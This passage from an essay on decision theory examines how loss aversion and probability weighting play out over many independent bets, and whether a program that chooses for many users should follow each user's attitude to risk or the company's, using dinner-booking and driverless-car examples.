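As the number of tosses grows, the score per toss approaches $50, the figure under expected utility. The total gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so caution and loss aversion both matter less. With a loss aversion of 2.25 and no probability weighting, a single toss is worth −$12.50, but a series of 100 tosses loses money less than once in 2,000 times. An adviser with a wealthy client could recommend the 100 tosses without knowing which of these models fits the client.

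This happens only if the bets gain money on average. With fair bets, the average gain stays at zero while the spread grows, so someone who squares probabilities likes the package less the longer it gets. The risks also have to be largely independent. If every pair of bets had a correlation of 0.5 and the total followed a normal distribution, caution would lower the value of each bet by at least $60, however many there were, and the person should refuse them all. Shares that fall together in a crash are more like these correlated bets than like coin tosses. The gains must also add up, which they don't for someone who stakes everything on one start-up after another. Finally, the client has to care about the total, because someone who feels each loss separately will find the hundredth toss as unattractive as the first.

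Even when all these conditions hold, a client who can quit after any toss may not complete the package. A naive client who squares probabilities will play 98 times and then stop, because they value the last two tosses together at −$12.50. A sophisticated client will never start, even though they value the whole package at $4,155. They know they would refuse the last toss, so the one before it becomes the last, and they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

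The case for binding is much stronger here than it was with the urn. Continuing at any point loses the client at most $25 by their own valuation, and the whole package is worth far more. A helper can get most of the benefit by asking the client to approve a policy once, such as declining extended warranties on everything they buy, instead of asking about each purchase.

### One program and many users

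A program can make separate choices for thousands of people. In 2022 Johanna Thoma asked whether it should follow the attitude to risk of each user, who faces one risk, or of the company or regulator that in effect makes all the choices at once.

Kate, the cautious diner who squares probabilities, prefers a certain dinner worth 4 to an even chance of one worth 10. Suppose the program serves 10,000 users exactly like her, and whether one gets a table doesn't affect whether the others do. If the company also squares probabilities but applies this rule to the total utility of all users, sending everyone to the new restaurant scores about 49,700 and booking the mediocre one scores 40,000. The company therefore prefers the new restaurant while each user prefers the mediocre one, even though they all have the same utilities and the same attitude to risk.

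I think the program should follow Kate here, because she gets one dinner, not the average of 10,000. If she doesn't get a table, it doesn't help her that other users did. It would be different if the company shared the gains, for example by paying for another dinner whenever someone failed to get in. Thoma's question is hardest when the program puts other people at risk, as a driverless car does. A passenger's taste for risk doesn't justify endangering a pedestrian, and the company may be the only party that can consider the total number of people its cars will hurt.

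The program may also make many choices for Kate alone. If it books 300 dinners a year and her luck on one night doesn't affect the next, trying the new restaurant every time scores about 1,450 for the year, while the safe choice scores 1,200. If Kate cares about how well she eats over the year, the program should take the chance every night, even though she would refuse it for a single dinner. If each wasted evening bothers her, it should keep making the safe choice. The program can't tell from her choices about single dinners which is true of her, so it should show her both totals and ask.
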